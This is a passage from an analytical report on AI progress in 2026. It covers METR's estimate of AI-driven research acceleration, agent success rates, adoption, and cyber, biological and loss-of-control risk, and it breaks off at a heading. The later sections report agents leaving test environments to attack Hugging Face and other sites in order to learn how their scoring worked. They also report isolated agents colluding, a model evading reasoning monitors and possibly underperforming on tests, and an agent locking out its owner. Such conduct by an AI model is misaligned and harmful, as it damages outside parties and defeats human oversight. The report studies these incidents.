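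The 80% figure is the weakest of METR's main numbers. A benchmark index can show that progress sped up, but it cannot separate the effect of AI tools from that of better ideas, new staff or a change of priorities. The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, but METR finds them hard to interpret. METR also says its estimate of the acceleration may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

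METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, data and compute for experiments that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. Outside readers therefore cannot check the part of the assessment that matters most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

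### Faster coding and faster research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The usual objection to treating this as an eightfold speedup in research is that research also includes choosing questions, waiting for experiments to run, interpreting the results and agreeing on what to do next.

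Suppose that coding takes a share p of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding s times as fast while everything else stays the same. Then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If coding is half the work and becomes instant, a project that took ten weeks still takes five, so the total speed at most doubles. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Coding's share of the time | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding instant |
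|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 5.9 times | 20 times |

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast, the formula gives an overall speedup of about 1.8, the same as the rough estimate above of AI's own contribution at Anthropic. The match may be a coincidence, because nobody has published the true share of coding, and lines of code are a poor measure of work done. But the calculation shows that an eightfold rise in code output is consistent with a twofold rise in progress.

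One of several replies to the argument uses the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reports. Thomas Kwa, in a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to work out what that rise implies about researchers' total output. A comment on his post describes a strict bottleneck, in which every unit of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If each took half the time, the other work would keep finished code from more than doubling. For a strict bottleneck to allow eight times as much code, coding would have to take at least 87.5% of the time.

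So at least one assumption must be wrong. AI may also have sped up the other work, by reading papers, designing experiments and analysing results. Researchers may have changed how they work, for example by writing code to test ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one. Either would raise the total speed-up above the limit. Or much of the extra code may be worth little, in which case the limit would still hold. Kwa warns that the modelling is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree with it, and that Claude has checked the mathematics but no other person has.

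A second reply is that bottlenecks can shift. Once coding takes almost no time or money, a company has a strong reason to work on whatever is now slowest, and it can direct its AI systems there too. If experiments are waiting for compute, software that uses the chips more efficiently shortens the wait. But software cannot remove some delays. Researchers cannot learn in the first week of a two-month training run how the finished model will behave, and a company that needs more chips may have to wait for them to be made.

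METR's assessment partly avoids the dispute because AECI measures finished models, which already reflect every delay in the development process. The bottleneck argument is a strong reason to reject the claim that eight times the code means eight times the progress, but a weak reason to reject a doubling, since a company could double its progress while half of its research stayed as slow as before. The argument matters more for going from two times to four, which would require faster progress on that remaining half.

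### Self-reports and the R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than the benchmark index shows. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

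Such reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on some tasks and forbidding them on others. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the result: the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had raised it by 19%. They used early-2025 tools such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial doesn't measure how much today's models help.

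The trend in self-reported speed-ups may deserve more attention than their level. *wunan's Shortform* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. If people always exaggerated by the same factor, a rise from about 3 to 12 would still reflect a real fourfold gain. But the surveys asked different people in different ways. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the staff survey too small and poorly framed. It also noted that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no".

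In September Anthropic published a measure that depends less on how productive people feel. Its R&D Automation Index gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index could change because a model classified the same work differently. The index also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If the 26% had taken 26% of everybody's time and Claude made it instant, the work overall would be only 1.35 times as fast.

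That is less than METR's estimate, but the two figures could both be right because AI also helps with work that people lead. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its internal research by mid-2027. That projection rests on only six months of growth from almost nothing, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

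### The redactions and Anthropic's threshold

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it describes what is missing in general terms. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

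Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the methods could spread the acceleration that METR was investigating. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but not from a government that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

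A later arrangement may leave Anthropic less control over what METR publishes. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and the right to publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact some categories of information, including certain details of how it builds its models.

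Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will match safeguards to its models' capabilities, uses a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress as an early warning threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

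In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", in a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

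In September, Anthropic again found that it had not reached the threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra went further than METR's review, concluding in November from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Part of this disagreement comes from using different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. AECI compares recent progress with progress before October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI and the pace may have been unusually slow. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it has sped up progress since then by a factor of about 1.7, which is below the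 threshold of two. Including the help AI already gave before October 2025 could raise the figure above two. People could also dispute how long the faster pace must last to count as "sustained".

The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between a reported 1.9 and 2.1 is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are. That difference can still determine whether the company has to act under its policy, and Anthropic makes that decision itself. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. Outsiders could compare that analysis with METR's only if Anthropic stated which earlier period it uses as the baseline and whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part that AI caused.

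## Checking benchmark gains against real work

Benchmark scores may rise faster than models' usefulness for real work. The best public data for checking this come from OpenAI, which tracks how often AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps alone) succeed at tasks its researchers give them.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports how often agents successfully completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

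The method comes from an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI classifier goes through past sessions, sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain. This probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, because outcomes are hardest to establish for vague, open-ended work. The human times are also estimates, with the same weakness as METR's estimates for its longest tasks.

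In the September data, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs correcting partway through can still save a researcher time, but it cannot run a project unattended.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
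| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

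A project usually needs several of these skills in a row. If an agent had to build an environment, launch a training run in it and monitor the run, and success at each step were independent, it would complete all three without help only about 8% of the time. The success rate can be much higher when a person steps in where the agent is weak, which helps explain why researchers value the agents so highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents.

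OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Such changes could raise or lower the success rate. As researchers learn what agents do badly, they will stop asking for it, and the rate will rise even if the model stays the same. Researchers who trust the agents more may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the rate. OpenAI's September data show staff delegating longer and higher-level work over time, so the second effect is real, but nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

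OpenAI also reported that its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index, according to TechRadar. Epoch's own figures show a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions use different benchmarks, so the difference may mean little.

During the same year, OpenAI's average use of agents rose from 0.5 agent workdays per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October, where an agent workday is eight hours of continuous running. This elevenfold rise has so far come with at most a modest rise in the rate of progress, much less than the doubling METR estimated for Anthropic. This favours the sceptics for now, but models take months to build, so most of the research behind OpenAI's current models probably predates the increase in agent use. The full effect of that increase would not reach the index until 2027.

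### Naam's comparison with the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside the companies is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then converts scores on Epoch's index into the horizons expected on METR's benchmark. These are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long as their horizons on real tasks.

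Part of the gap may come from how people estimate human time. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, that difference could explain a factor of ten, leaving OpenAI's agents about three times worse than the benchmark suggests. The benchmark figure is also converted from another index, and a similar conversion overestimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon.

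For policy, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if performance on real work doubled every four months, as benchmark performance does, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam argues that performance on real work is growing far more slowly. He writes that OpenAI's real 80% horizon lengthened much less from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

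OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of this claim. Treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), and draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month. The curves give these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
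| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the two-hour tasks that anchor it, so the exact values deserve little trust. But they show how the same data can support both Naam's claim and the case for rapid progress. At 50% success, the horizon on real work grew about two and a half times in seven months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling but still about fivefold a year. At 80% success, it hardly grew, and at that rate the five doublings would take about eight years.

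The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. One possible reason is that some requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. When many of the remaining failures are of this kind, the 80% horizon rises slowly as models improve. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such cases, but it relies on an estimate of how common they are.

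Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on what happens after a failure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that no data exist for 95% or 99%. He is right about work that a company wants to leave unsupervised, since somebody has to find the half that went wrong. But a person attacking computer networks may lose little by trying again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is 89%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and a failed attack may alert the defender. Even so, the slow growth of the 80% horizon is much better evidence against the rapid automation of research than against a rapid rise in misuse.

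### Work that a program cannot score

Real work also differs from benchmark tasks in ways that task length does not capture. Lee notes that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well. Companies find it harder to train models for such work because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success.

In November 2026 METR tested models on two tasks of this kind, both relevant to automating AI research. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed the tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work is needed.

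These results are evidence against the idea that models are about to run research by themselves, since a researcher who cannot tell a useful experiment from a useless one will waste most of a large computing budget. But they are weak evidence about the rate of progress. A score of zero does not show how close the models came to passing, and METR would need to repeat the tests on later models to find a trend. METR's staff, who are experts in this kind of work, also set the passing standard by their own judgement.

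*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes a longer test that Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan helped run. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original work was unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

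The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

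Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also predates GPT-6 Astra. But reviewer bias is unlikely to explain the pattern in the logs, because ignoring explicit limits on paper length or leaving half a budget unused is a failure by any standard.

METR has also compared agents with people on a real project where progress is easy to measure, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% of speed-up. It gave six models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%. GPT-5 and Claude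 Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

Those gains are small, and the project's maintainer found many of the ideas unoriginal. He still thought about 70% of them could in principle go into the project. The older models contributed nothing, so the comparison is also evidence of improvement on real research. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

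Some OpenAI researchers have also begun to credit AI with a role in developing ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, researchers who work on the first stage of training said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, Infobae reports. Researchers who work on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all their core ideas. Staff also complained that agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close checking.

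Cotra gives the best examples of benchmarks understating what agents can do. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. All of these jobs had very clear specifications. A benchmark can therefore overstate how well models do short tasks with vague goals and still understate how well they do long tasks with clear ones.

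### Output and adoption

If AI were transforming software development, one would expect more software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Developers still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users. Anthropic's code output has likewise grown much faster than its progress.

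Downloads are the weakest of the three measures of capability. Users have limited time and attention, so downloads might stay flat even if every new program were excellent. Releases are a better measure, though they also miss improvements to existing programs.

Adoption is growing even more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% between two rounds of the same US Census question, eight months apart. At that rate, the share would take over two years to double. The survey question doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so it would miss a company that moved from occasional chatbot queries to agents running all day.

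Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators like these to the statements of people in the industry. AI companies cannot raise market figures by training on a test, but these figures measure how far the economy has adopted AI, which may lag years behind what models can do.

### The "normal technology" argument

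In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor base a general argument on this lag. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products across the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its work, and a better model shortens few of these steps. They compare this to electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

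If AI spreads in this way, its effects will arrive over decades even if capabilities double every few months. Governments would see the effects in some firms and industries before others, and could respond with ordinary legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety-critical industries to be among the slowest to adopt AI, because of existing regulation and the harm accidents can cause.

The argument is persuasive for harms that grow with use, such as job losses or biased decisions by employers and banks. The Census figures and the study of software releases fit it. The argument is also a good reason to doubt forecasts of a transformed economy that are based on benchmark gains alone.

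Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the argument from slow adoption works much less well for harms that require only a few users, such as cyberattacks. Their remedy is to make society more resilient, which relies on defenders moving quickly, but many defenders are the slow-moving organisations the argument describes. A water company that takes three years to adopt a new AI tool may take just as long to adopt AI-assisted security.

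Some harms can occur before a model has any outside users. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down part of its training system.

Adoption inside an AI company can also be much faster than in the wider economy. The share of US firms using AI rose by four percentage points in eight months, while OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold in five months. These researchers write their own tools, need no outside approval and have strong reasons to try the newest model as soon as it is ready. If AI starts to speed up its own development sharply, it will happen in a handful of such companies, so slow adoption elsewhere gives lawmakers no extra time.

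## Judging how near present systems are to serious harm

A growth rate shows how fast models are approaching a dangerous level, but not how close they are to it. To estimate that, companies test new models against capability thresholds, the levels at which they expect a model to need stronger safeguards. A model above a threshold causes harm only if someone gets past its safeguards and uses it on a target whose defences fail, or if the model acts outside its instructions. The case for emergency measures therefore depends on safeguards and defences as well as on test scores.

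### Cyberattacks

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating severe risks. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

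The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best outside check on the second of these. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on a much harder range. The figures for the earlier ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

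| Range | Simulated target | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with strong security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

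AISI did not plant a route into Zero Energy. It gave the models a goal and an administrator's credential in the company's research network, but no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released 11 weeks earlier. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but luck cannot explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol.

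The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some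 UK company networks on their own.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen before. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI knows these models better than almost anyone outside the companies, so its mistake is a good reason to distrust confident estimates of how long any remaining barrier will hold.

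Some barriers to serious harm remain. The security firm Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a 39% success rate on challenges labeled Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. The labels are a rough guide at best, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra later found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved and no model broke into a fully protected target.

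*2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI thinks its own findings support the Critical rating. Those findings fit the part of the definition about novel attacks from a broad goal. Irregular's results make it more doubtful that the part about many hardened real systems is met.

#### Safeguards and their limits

The public versions of these models refuse most requests for help with attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests written to trick the model into helping, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Between the same two models, average success on Irregular's tests of complete attacks rose from 27% to 59%. Multiplying the share that got through by the attack success rate gives a crude measure of the danger that an outsider could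 use. It fell from about 11% to 5%, so by that measure the stronger model was safer to release.

The measure fails for attacks the older model could not carry out at all. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so no improvement in refusals could offset GPT-6.2 Astra's success there. Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next. In early tests, Astra resisted such tricks less well than its predecessor. OpenAI tightened the model's refusals in response, which made work somewhat harder for legitimate security researchers.

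Refusals protect people only while a company controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its refusals. Haigh, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027. With that lag, they would match Astra between January and March.

#### Attacks outside the laboratory

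The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which took services down or gave attackers a foothold. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency found these attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no capabilities that ordinary criminals lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. So there is a gap between what models did on AISI's range and what attackers are known to have done with them.

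The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November shows how hard it is to establish AI's role in an attack. Prime Minister Burnham called it AI-enabled, while his office said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that nobody has explained how the attackers got in, or whether AI helped them or ran the intrusion itself. The department took services offline but kept paying pensions and benefits, and it found no evidence that personal details had been compromised, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026).

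*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data in one continuous sequence. The regulator was still investigating in September.

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. Astra was released just after that year ended, so the next count will be the first to reflect models of its strength. The agency also considers it highly likely that a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028.

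### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for models that could help people make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help for expert teams with more resources, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

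In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. That judgement depends on whether the model could help make weapons that nobody has made before. Testing this directly would mean trying to make one, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from safer tasks and expert opinion.

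In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved. The difference was not significant.

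Those percentages represent four people in the AI group and five in the other group, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

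The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, because about 95% of the participants with access to them failed. It also shows that scores on written biology tests overstate what a beginner can do with AI in a laboratory. But it does not rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not test the trained people CB-2 concerns. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

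Tests that don't involve human participants show no sudden jump in newer models' biological capability. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". SecureBio, a biosecurity group with early access to the model, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in capability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model deserves a "Critical" rating in biology, but worries that it may recognise tests and underperform on them. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition than in GPT-6 Astra, which makes a flat score less reassuring.

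Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help people evade that screening when tested without the separate filters that OpenAI adds around the model. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November, and found that a corrected version refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the problem would have mattered only if the outer filters failed. Outside testing found the problem and confirmed the fix in under three weeks, but OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary.

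On present evidence, biological risks are further from an emergency than cyber risks. But the evidence on biological risks is thinner and older, and misjudging them could lead to far more deaths.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system that acts against their intentions. A threshold for it is hard to write because the risk depends on how a model behaves and how closely people watch it, as well as on what it can do. OpenAI's nearest category is AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level in that category. Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that in some tests the model was better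 than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cyber evaluation between 11 and 13 July. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how the AI found new vulnerabilities, left its test environment and entered the company's working network. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

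Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. The delay is at least as worrying as the break-in, since a company cannot stop agents whose activity it hasn't noticed.

Other cases followed or came to light over the summer. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed for July and August. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic reported in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package one of the models had published ran on 15 systems. AISI also had an incident, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

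In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked a system that ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* calls an Australian national healthcare database. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, identifies it as Medicare's statistics reporting service, which sounds less alarming than a store of patient records. Carlson also lists access to a research organisation's non-public data and changes to another party's database. These are real violations, but they are far less serious than deaths or a failed power grid.

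Another incident occurred in October, when the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to obtain official answers from Epoch AI to maths problems that did not exist. The company knew the task was impossible and repeatedly told the agents never to give up. About 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website and tried to reach confidential records. The Russian site andreyex.ru reported in *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* that when researchers moved the experiment to a copy of Epoch AI's site, some agents got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

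Mowshowitz also reprints a November account of a GPT-6.2 Astra agent that took over a start-up's group of agents and locked one of the founders out of his main means of controlling it. This is a single anecdote from the people involved, and the damage was small, but it is one of the few cases in which people lost control of their own system, not just of where an agent went.

### Two readings of the incidents

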